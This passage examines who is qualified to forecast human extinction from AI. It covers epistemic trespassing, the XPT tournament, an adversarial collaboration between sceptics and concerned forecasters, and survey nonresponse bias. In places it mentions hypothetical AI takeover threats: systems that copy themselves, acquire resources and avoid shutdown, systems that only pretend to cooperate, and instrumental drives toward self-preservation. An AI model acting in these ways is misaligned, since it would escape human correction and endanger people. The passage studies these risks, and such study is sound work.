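They can also reply that shared values don't disqualify a profession, since nearly all doctors want their patients to live and we still trust their prognoses. But doctors who are too gloomy or too cheerful find out when their patients recover or die. Existential-risk researchers get no such correction, so a shared outlook could influence for decades which dangers they look for and which arguments they find convincing. Goldman likewise warns that members of any field that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to collect some of the relevant evidence or to see why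 it matters.

Wider participation would help in deciding which outcomes count as catastrophes and how much risk is acceptable, since the public has as much right as any specialist to make those judgments. But the public has no special insight into how likely those outcomes are, and the survey in which its median estimate fell from 2% to one in 30 million is a reason not to settle the probabilities by a vote.

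### Expertise on one question at a time

These accounts support calling someone an expert on existential risk only if we say which questions their expertise covers. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, an overview of the definitions, suggests that Goldman's weak expertise is ordinary expertise in a very specific domain, the literature of a field. The other parts of an extinction forecast can also be treated as separate domains, some of which give a forecaster more to learn from than others.

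| Question | What a forecaster can learn from | Expertise possible |
|---|---|---|
| How often do large asteroids hit the Earth? | Thousands of smaller impacts, and physics | Strong |
| What will AI systems be able to do next year? | Results that arrive within the year | Strong enough to test and improve |
| How fast would a given virus spread? | Laboratory work and past epidemics | Strong for familiar viruses, weaker for new ones |
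| How would governments respond to a first AI disaster? | A few loosely similar crises | Slight |
| How likely is extinction by 2100? | No outcomes at all | Knowledge of the arguments and evidence |

Even Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile and that a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill at others.

The XPT's expert labels depended on the subject of the question but not on how far ahead the forecast was. A nuclear specialist counted as a domain expert on nuclear war both for questions about the next few years, when forecasts could be checked against outcomes, and for questions about extinction by 2100.

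Someone can be good at most parts of a forecast without being good at the total. If an estimate is the product of several probabilities and one of them could be ten times too high, the total could be too, however well the forecaster knows the others. Goldman (2018) proposed defining experts by what their special knowledge or skill lets them do for laypeople. On that definition, a virologist who can tell a government which laboratory accidents would be most dangerous can be an expert on extinction risk, even if her estimate of the chance of extinction is no better than anyone else's.

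## Does training in software or machine learning qualify someone to judge extinction risk?

A software engineer asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is in much the same position as the virologist asked about an engineered virus. She knows part of the subject well, and how far that qualifies her depends on how much that part affects the answer. A rough way to find out is to split the event into steps, each of which matters only if the earlier ones happen.

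### From a working system to extinction

| Link | Who knows most about it | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds very powerful AI systems by 2100 | Machine-learning researchers, software and chip engineers | 0.9 |
| The systems pursue harmful ends, or people misuse them | AI safety researchers and, for misuse, specialists in terrorism and crime | 0.2 |
| They defeat human countermeasures | Military planners, computer-security and public-health specialists, scholars of government | 0.3 |
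| Nobody survives | Epidemiologists, and researchers on disasters, food supply and remote populations | 0.2 |

Each probability assumes that the links above it have held, so the total is their product, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0108, or about 1.1%. If the engineer becomes certain that powerful systems are coming, which is her own subject, 0.9 becomes 1 and the total rises only to 1.2%. A moderate change of mind about a subject she has never studied matters far more. If a disaster researcher then persuades her that the chance of nobody surviving is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the total doubles to about 2.4%.

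Becoming certain of a link with probability *p* multiplies the total by 1/*p*, so certainty adds least where people already expect the link to hold. But if the engineer found good reason to put the chance of powerful AI this century at 0.01, the total would fall to about one in 8,000, even if the generals and epidemiologists didn't change their estimates. She can therefore justify a very low estimate of the risk from within her own field, but she would have to rely on other people's fields to justify a high one.

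*The Extinction Tournament* describes a similar test with real forecasters, in which the XPT's organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is a larger increase than in the invented example, but the estimate remained low even after the forecasters had assumed away most of their doubts about the technology.

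How much of the question the engineer can answer also depends on its wording. The AI Impacts survey counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so its version doesn't include the last link. Without that link, the invented figures give 5.4%, and the disaster researcher has much less to contribute. The engineer is therefore better qualified to answer the AI Impacts question than the XPT's.

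The table also draws the boundaries too sharply. How engineers train a system affects what it pursues, and the system's skill at breaking into computers affects whether countermeasures work. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander divides the problem into three steps: human-level AI arrives, it wants to kill everyone, and it succeeds. He points out that if the second step refers to the first AI capable of killing everyone, the third is certain by definition. Defining the second step this way moves all the military questions into a step that seems to belong to AI researchers.

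### Experts outside their field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, describes specialists who answer such questions anyway. An epistemic trespasser can judge well in one field but passes judgment in another, where she lacks that competence. Ballantyne's main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and did not find the benefits he claimed.

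According to Ballantyne, an expert must have enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question "hybridized" if it needs evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction is at least as hybridized.

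When a question spans several fields, specialists can easily stray outside their expertise because they recognise part of their own subject in it. Linus Pauling crossed an obvious boundary when he moved from chemistry to cancer treatment. The boundary is less obvious to an engineer asked about extinction from AI, who sees a question about AI and may not notice when her answer starts to depend on forecasting a war.

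Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions about subjects outside their competence, though not to their investigating those subjects. He thinks that discovering you have trespassed in this way is a reason to become less confident, unless you have a good defence. He considers three defences and thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of them.

A trespasser might argue that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. An engineer might say, for example, that military knowledge is irrelevant because a superintelligent system would outwit any army. She may be right, but her claim is about armies as well as AI. Ballantyne warns that outsiders find it easy to dismiss a field but hard to judge reliably whether it deserves dismissal.

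Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question. Extinction from AI requires every link in the chain to hold, so an engineer who proved that powerful AI was impossible could rule out extinction without consulting anyone, but one who proved that powerful AI was inevitable would still need the other fields to judge the remaining links.

Trespassers can also argue that their skills transfer. Ballantyne reviews psychological research and finds that skills transfer best between similar tasks. In one experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling food in the street failed at similar sums on paper. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep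 and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number.

An engineer who has spent years finding out how software fails can probably apply much of that skill to computer security. Predicting how a frightened government would behave is further from her work, and she has no track record showing that her skill applies there.

Geopolitical forecasters need the same defence. They proved their skill on short-run questions with a known type of outcome, and even if that skill transfers perfectly to extinction risk, they still depend on specialists for the evidence.

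Philosophers developed many of the arguments that advanced AI would seek power, and they are good at finding gaps in such arguments. But whether machines trained in a particular way acquire lasting goals is an empirical question, and a valid argument can rest on a false premise about it. Ballantyne includes his fellow philosophers in his criticism, mentioning Colin McGinn, whose book on disgust drew complaints from reviewers that he had ignored the scientific research on it.

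If all these people are trespassing, disqualifying trespassers would leave nobody to ask. Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and proposes that they never do it alone. They can learn the other fields, work with people who know them, or make confident claims only about narrower questions. For example, an engineer might estimate only how likely a system is to resist shutdown, and leave others to judge what would happen next.

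A mixed panel resembles the collaboration he recommends, but taking the median of everyone's overall estimate gives each engineer's guess about human survival as much weight as each disaster researcher's. An organiser could instead ask each group about the link it specialises in and multiply the answers. Somebody would still have to choose the links, and a mistake there would spoil the result even if the specialists were good.

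It is also unclear who gets to call someone a trespasser. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, criticises Ballantyne for assuming that trespassing is easy to recognise. One of Ballantyne's examples is the biologist Richard Dawkins writing about religion, and the post questions whether Dawkins was trespassing at all. The boundaries are even less settled for AI risk, where a safety researcher and a machine-learning professor each have an interest in drawing them to exclude the other. The researcher can accuse the professor of dismissing a literature he hasn't read, and the professor can reply that the researcher has never trained a large model.

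Levy and Varley offer a more usable standard in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers can claim relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this isn't enough. A justified trespasser must also know to whom to defer and how, which they take to mean treating other people's opinions and the shape of the debate very seriously. A reader can look for this in a forecaster's written reasons without deciding which field the question belongs to. An engineer who gives a 30% chance of extinction and never mentions the obstacles to killing everyone fails the test. So does a forecaster who gives 0.1% because earlier predictions about AI were hype, without examining current systems.

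### Is AI risk a question about software or about war?

Readers of the XPT results disagreed about which group had the relevant knowledge. In one online discussion, a commenter argued that generalists have advantages in geopolitics that they lack in AI. Everyone grows up with news about wars and elections, so even amateurs understand them passably well. Forecasters can also start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. AI is more technical, the relevant systems don't exist yet, and nobody has a good set of similar cases.

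Another commenter called these good points but replied that extinction from a rogue AI would require some kind of struggle with humanity, so forecasting it is partly geopolitical forecasting. The commenter said that AI experts know about software development, but not about managing threats between states or about future weapons. The commenter would take their predictions about new AI models seriously, but not a claim that an AI could build all-powerful nanomachines that take over the planet in a month.

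Both commenters are right about some of the links. Superforecasters have an advantage in judging how governments would respond, and AI researchers have one in judging what the systems will be like. The lack of base rates deprives generalists of their best tool, but it helps the AI experts less than the first commenter suggests, because they have no better tool to use instead. Shorter-term results haven't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

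The dispute also assumes that the AI experts on the panel knew a lot about machine learning. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and was more worried about AI than most other superforecasters, doubted this. In an account that *The Extinction Tournament* quotes, he recalls meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the subject experts he dealt with. He supposed the experts had qualified by publishing something respectable on AI, nuclear, climate or biological risks, and guessed that they would do better than chance, though perhaps not by much.

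McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament because the organisers had divided participants into groups, so he may not have met the panel's well-published AI researchers. He also judged other people's knowledge by his own, so he could have misjudged anyone who knew things he didn't. But another participant, who disagreed with him about the danger, also found technical knowledge scarce, complaining that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning.

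McCluskey's account also shows that the group made little use of the technical knowledge it had. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions and encouraged them to cover more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. That objection weakened after McCluskey pointed the person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes.

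In that exchange, technical knowledge improved a forecast by removing a mistaken reason for thinking that powerful AI was far off. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. On his account, the forecasters had real technical differences but little chance to settle them during the tournament.

### Do people who know the arguments worry more?

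McCluskey complained that the experts he met didn't know enough about machine learning. Many machine-learning researchers, in turn, don't know enough about extinction risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and estimated the response rate at 10%. About two-thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Most of the few AI safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, in which Field also took part.

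Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. It is central to the argument that an AI could become dangerous without anyone giving it a harmful goal. 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a basic statistical method. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

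The people least familiar with the safety terms were the least worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

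Knowing about instrumental convergence was only modestly correlated (−0.23) with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, although Field concludes that the connection is strong. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in opinion that familiarity accounts for, about 5%. Much of that may come from the safety researchers. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered those questions. If those seven rated their knowledge of the term two points higher than everyone else did on the five-point scale, that difference alone would probably account for more than half of the correlation.

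It is also unclear whether knowing the arguments makes people worry or worrying leads them to learn the arguments. People who have never met the argument for instrumental convergence may be calm because they don't know it. But people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it and pick up the terminology, while those who think the subject is science fiction are unlikely to. Friends or colleagues could also pass on both the worry and the terminology.

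In a small experiment within Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field randomly assigned each person an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages' effects were not statistically significant. If ignorance were the main reason people weren't worried, an explanation of the danger should have worried them more than an article on something else. But a few minutes' reading is a weak treatment, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect.

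The vocabulary test also misses people who know an idea by another name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A machine-learning researcher can accept much of the safety argument without having read the papers that introduced its terms.

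The safety researchers, for their part, were somewhat less familiar with the harder machine-learning terms, especially Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. That is a poor reason to dismiss them, since someone can understand a modern language model without knowing much about Markov random fields. But it does undermine the idea that the worried people simply know more.

### Eight weeks of argument

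The institute that ran the XPT also conducted a longer test of whether ignorance explains the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them.

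For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over the course of the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

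The sceptics had learned the material that Field's respondents lacked, but their forecasts hardly changed. The organisers asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this might be the most important century, and most of them attended sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Afterwards, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

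This result counts against ignorance as the main explanation, but only for people like these. The organisers chose sceptics who had already been through the XPT and still gave low figures, which probably excluded anyone easily persuaded. The instruction also went mostly to the sceptics, who got extra reading and expert sessions, all about AI, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project. A fuller test would also have given the concerned group a course on war, pandemics and how societies recover from disasters.

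The two groups largely agreed on the part of the argument that engineers know best, which is whether powerful AI will be developed. The organisers defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics, who thought catastrophe very unlikely, gave a median probability of 90% that it would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Their disagreement about catastrophe therefore lies mainly in other parts of the argument.

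The concerned group's median estimate for existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics'. When the organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about five comes from disagreement about whether such a deadly event would end in an existential catastrophe. This way of dividing the gap is rough, because nobody gave these ratios directly and a collapse could happen more slowly. But it suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would turn harmful and whether people could stop it, and less about who would survive.

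Engineering still matters to part of this, because the question about powerful AI didn't separate a system that outperforms people at most office work from one that can run an industrial economy without them. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many less common tasks would still need people. An engineer who works on robots or on automating whole jobs has evidence about both points.

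The participants also argued about matters that computer-science courses don't cover. One sceptic pointed to Iqaluit, an Arctic Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people, reachable only by air or sea. Another mentioned the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. A concerned participant replied that an AI might first spend years winning public support for a way of life that left few people out of reach. The two groups disagreed about whether governments would react in time. The sceptics expected strict regulation once the danger became visible, while the concerned group cited the near misses of the Cold War and the slow response to climate change.

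The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics stressed that extinction would require many steps, any of which could fail. A concerned participant said that survival also requires many things to go right. If humanity needs four safeguards and each independently has an 80% chance of holding, all four hold only about 41% of the time. The two sides can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about whether safety or disaster needs a special explanation, and knowing how to build software doesn't settle that.

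In one recorded call, a sceptic with the alias Blake conceded that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time, yet put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley, a concerned participant, couldn't reconcile those views. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to developments nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why people should end up fine in 99% of those. Wesley's own estimate depended mostly on whether researchers could solve two technical problems, supervising systems more capable than people and detecting systems that only pretend to cooperate. But Wesley also put the chance of survival at about 50% if researchers failed to solve them, and that judgment wasn't technical either.

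In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The paper lists as an open question whether professional training explains that difference. If it does, training might affect people's forecasts through the kinds of argument they have learned to trust, as well as through what they know about AI.

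Machine-learning engineers can help most clearly by providing the demonstrations that the sceptics want. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. The best one they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Nine of the 11 sceptics said that a yes would make them more worried, but six of the nine sceptics who answered a question about AI solving new mathematical problems said that this would make no difference to their forecasts.

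Even so, learning the answer to the METR question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but thought a yes only 1% likely. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to about 23% after a no. A sceptic called James added that a system might pass such a test only barely, or have the abilities without using them to harm anyone. Someone would need to understand how the system works to judge whether it had passed barely or easily.

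## Who volunteers, who answers and who drops out?

The 22 people in that collaboration were chosen for their opinions. Most organisers choose people for their work instead. Opinions can still shape those panels, because people decide for themselves whether to enter a field, join a panel, answer the questions and stay to the end.

Suppose that 200 people in a profession of 1,000 are alarmed about AI, and an organiser sends all 1,000 a survey. The alarmed people find the subject urgent, so 40% of them answer, while only 10% of the others do. Each group then sends 80 replies, so half of the respondents are alarmed, even though the organiser invited everyone and every respondent answered honestly. If each alarmed person puts the chance of extinction at 20% and everyone else puts it at 1%, the profession's median estimate is 1%, but one more alarmed respondent would make the survey's median 20%.

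Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't. Suppose a profession has one alarmed member for every four who are not alarmed, and alarmed members are four times as likely to answer. Respondents would then be evenly split between the two groups.

Selection at other stages multiplies the odds in the same way. Suppose 5% of students worry about AI, and worrying doubles a person's chance of entering the field, joining a panel, answering and staying. The odds that a person is worried then rise from 1:19 among students to 16:19 among those who remain. Worried people make up 46% of that final group, although no single stage looks badly skewed.

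Self-selection can produce a sample whose estimates are far higher than those of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also the speaker. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. Beforehand, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. Afterwards, it was between 60% and 80%. The AI researchers who answered a very similar question for AI Impacts in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

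Self-selection doesn't explain all of that gap. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Their question about priorities is easier to compare, because other pollsters had used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. The groups differ in other ways too, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but people who found the book's title absurd had probably stayed at home, and the survey would have missed them even if everyone in the room had answered.

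### Entering the field

In the XPT, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an EA meetup. The experts had also spent far more time working on existential risk. A representative sample of people who study existential risk would include many from EA, so neither difference shows that the organisers recruited badly. If the experts' views are skewed, much of the skew may have arisen years earlier, when they decided what to work on.

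Machine-learning researchers chose their careers too. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone has a reason not to help build it, although some people join AI companies to make the technology safer. Kestin and Soares mention that career selection could lower AI researchers' estimates of the danger. A panel that excluded everyone who works on existential risk would therefore still be self-selected.

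People who enter a field because of their opinions don't necessarily make biased forecasts, since good evidence may have shaped those opinions. Seismologists probably worry about earthquakes more than most people do, but that isn't a reason to adjust their forecasts to match the public's. If careful people come to take AI risk seriously by studying it, and some of them then make it their work, adjusting their estimates to remove the effect of their worry would also remove what they learned.

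This defence works best if the people who enter the field have all seen the same strong evidence, and is weaker if each starts with a rough impression. Suppose the evidence supports an estimate of 5%, and 1,000 students reach honest but imprecise estimates, half of them 2% and half 8%. If the students at 8% become risk researchers and the rest become accountants, the researchers will have reasoned no worse than the accountants, but their median will be 8%. Without feedback to correct their estimates, the researchers would need some other reason to give weight to the accountants' opinions.

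The surveys don't clearly show which account is nearer the truth. Among AI Impacts' respondents, those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues caution, about a related pattern in their data, that respondents may have been concerned before they gave the subject much thought. Field's survey has the same difficulty. At Harvard, people who already knew the arguments well were not significantly more worried before the talk than people who didn't.

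The talk affected these groups differently. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So about an hour of argument, with objections from a moderator, can raise newcomers' estimates, and some people presumably enter the field after an experience like that. Yet the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration studied and debated for a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their estimates. A field that recruits the people its arguments persuade will therefore appear more united than the wider group who have examined those arguments.

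Organisers could ask panellists what they believed about the risk before they studied it. A researcher who expected the risk to be negligible and changed her mind after studying it is better evidence for the danger than one who was already convinced when she chose the subject. Panellists might misremember their earlier views, but old essays and forecasts could sometimes confirm their accounts.

### Joining a panel

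The XPT required months of work, which probably discouraged experts with demanding jobs and little interest in forecasting, regardless of their views on extinction. The workload may have discouraged sceptics most, since people who consider the danger imaginary have less reason to spend their free time discussing it.

An online commenter on the results suggested that personality affected which experts joined. Superforecasters already spent much of their spare time forecasting, so entering another tournament was normal for them, but it was a strange choice for an expert in virology or machine learning. The experts who joined might have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more willing to believe that humanity might die out this century. If so, this might partly explain why the experts on the panel were more worried than the superforecasters.

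The commenter also pointed to the experts' higher dropout rate, supposing that people who had made an odd decision were more likely to reconsider it. But experts with busy jobs would drop out more often whatever their personalities. An organiser could test the idea by giving panellists a standard personality questionnaire and checking whether the more open members of each group gave higher estimates. She would also need scores from some experts who had declined to join. Even a clear result would not settle who was right about extinction, since people who dislike strange ideas can reject a sound argument.

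Superforecasters also select themselves, but mostly before anyone invites them to a panel. They earned the title by answering many questions in their spare time, which few people want to do. Once they have it, they readily take part. Murphy and colleagues invited 67 superforecasters from Good Judgment's list to join LEAP, and the panel has 60 superforecasters. If all 60 came from those invitations, about 90% accepted.

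### Answering

The response from experts was far lower. Murphy and colleagues give the number of people on their expanded invitation lists and the number of those people who completed at least one survey. The proportions come to 11% for policy specialists, 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists, and 3.5% for people in industry. Overall the figure is 7%. (The counts don't include all of LEAP's 339 experts, probably because some joined on a colleague's recommendation.)

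The team also compared the first round's respondents with the people on its original lists. People with ties to EA made up 14% of the lists but 28% of the respondents, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the lists but 8% of the respondents. These figures suggest that people with EA ties were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, and lab employees about 0.4 times as likely. The ratios are rough because the respondents also included people the team invited later or found through recommendations.

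Murphy and colleagues defined EA ties broadly, including anyone who endorsed EA, who identified as close to it, whose employer had received EA funding, or whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk. Some of these people may not consider themselves members of the movement. Respondents also had more opportunity to identify themselves as close to EA than people who ignored the invitation did, which could account for some of the difference between the two groups.

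The shortage of lab employees may have little to do with their opinions. They are busy and well paid, so a promise of $2,000 for a year of surveys is unlikely to persuade many of them to take part. Some may also fear revealing confidential information. But if the employees who do answer are the most doubtful or the most enthusiastic about their employers, they won't represent their colleagues.

Grace and colleagues tried to stop opinions from affecting who answered the AI Impacts survey. They paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work, because people offered money in a trial had responded at a substantially higher rate. They also sent at least four reminders and described the topic vaguely in their invitations, as the future of AI progress. Recipients could still learn more, because the emails linked to earlier, well-publicized surveys. Of the people with working email addresses, 15%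 responded, which is about normal for a survey sent to so many.

Grace and colleagues later looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Respondents were 61% as likely as nonrespondents to work in industry and 66% as likely to be women. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people contacted overall. These differences seem to have had little effect on the extinction figures. The median was 5% among respondents in both academia and industry, and those with at least 1,000 citations were about as likely as everyone else to give extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more (59% against 58%).

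These checks compare researchers' careers, so they can miss a difference in opinions that would bias the results. A researcher's publications and employer don't usually show whether she expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Two equally cited professors in the same department could have opposite views, and only the worried one might answer.

The respondents' interest in the topic is a more direct but still partial check. Even if the 10.3% who had thought a great deal about the impacts of smarter-than-human machines had all given higher estimates than everyone else, removing them would lower the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers. So the survey's result does not depend on a small group of enthusiasts. But people who have thought less about AI may also worry about it and answer a survey for that reason.

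Response rates in Müller and Bostrom's four groups ranged from 65% for participants in the Oxford meetings on general AI to 10% for the Greek association. To find out what nonrespondents believed, they picked 28 at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki meeting and 17 from the hundred most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply. The three who replied all expected human-level machines earlier than the average for their group, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that sceptics were not responding.

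Three replies can't support much of a conclusion, as the researchers acknowledge. They also compared the replies only on when such machines would arrive, not on whether the result would be catastrophic. And people who answer after a personal appeal may have more in common with the original respondents than with the 25 who still refused.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI research who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, explained why he refused: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom had asked people to answer even if they thought the exercise futile, but Dreyfus refused because of the opinion they were trying to measure. His case doesn't show how many other sceptics refused.

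Even if Dreyfus had answered, the published dates might not have reflected his view. Respondents could answer "never" instead of giving a year, and Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers from the medians. Seven people said there would never be a 50% chance of such machines, and 28 of the 170 said the same of a 90% chance. Counting "never" as later than any year would move the median for a 90% chance to about the 60th percentile of the years people gave.

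The groups with higher response rates also thought catastrophe more likely. Assuming that human-level machines are built at some point, the Oxford participants gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 24%. The Thessaloniki participants, 49% of whom responded, gave 18%, the most-cited authors, 29% of whom responded, gave 8%, and the Greek researchers gave 6%. Müller and Bostrom report an overall average of 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who answered would lower that average to about 12%.

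This correction removes only the differences between the groups. It assumes that the 26 Greek researchers who answered were typical of the roughly 250 who were asked, and that the people on the invitation lists, two of which came from the organisers' own meetings, were the right population to survey.

### Staying

By one reader's account of the XPT report, 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. That would have left about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters.

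How dropouts affected the medians depends on whether the organisers kept their forecasts. Grace and colleagues list 88 superforecasters and 15 general experts behind the XPT's figures on extinction from AI, which is nearly everyone who enrolled in those groups. This suggests that the organisers kept the forecasts of people who later withdrew. If so, experts who dropped out still counted in the results but couldn't revise their forecasts after the later debates. If the organisers instead removed those forecasts, some of the fall in the AI experts' median from 6% to 3% could have come from worried experts leaving.

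Participants could also stay in the tournament while doing less. One recalled that the experts and superforecasters began exchanging arguments only after months of work, when effort had faded and posting on the forum was optional. Another lost motivation because the tournament demanded so much. A third kept going because they felt committed, believed in forecasting and wanted the prize money. The later debates therefore probably relied heavily on people with unusually strong reasons to continue, which is one of several possible reasons the two groups persuaded each other so little.

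In LEAP, the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but by only 4% between the second and third. The second drop ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy specialists. Many of the experts who would lose interest seem to have done so after the first round.

Researchers can study dropout more easily than the earlier kinds of selection, because people who leave a panel have usually answered some questions first. The LEAP team can check whether the people who left made different first-round forecasts from those who stayed, but it has no forecasts from people who never replied. AI Impacts can't make this comparison for everyone who left its 2023 survey, because 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing.

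### What a low response rate leaves open

With a high enough response rate, an organiser can limit the possible damage without knowing anything about the missing people. Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents at or below the median of everyone invited, and *q* the share of nonrespondents at or below it. Half of all the people invited must be at or below their own median, so

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q* = 0.5.

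*q* is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. If every nonrespondent is below the median, *q* is 1 and *p* is (*r* − 0.5)/*r*. If every nonrespondent is above it, *q* is 0 and *p* is 0.5/*r*. With a response rate of 80%, these limits are 0.375 and 0.625, so the median of everyone invited must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the answers, whatever the nonrespondents think. At 50% the limits are 0 and 1, and at any lower rate the nonrespondents outnumber the respondents and could put the median anywhere.

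| Group | Response rate | Where the invited group's median must lie |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters | About 90% | 44th to 56th percentile of the answers |
| Oxford meetings, 2012 | 65% | 23rd to 77th percentile |
| Thessaloniki meeting | 49% | Anywhere |
| Hundred most-cited AI authors | 29% | Anywhere |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | Anywhere |
| Greek AI association | 10% | Anywhere |
| LEAP experts | About 7% | Anywhere |

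The experts with the highest response rates in the table are the participants in two meetings about general AI, who are hardly typical of AI researchers. The other medians may still be right despite their low response rates, but defending them requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

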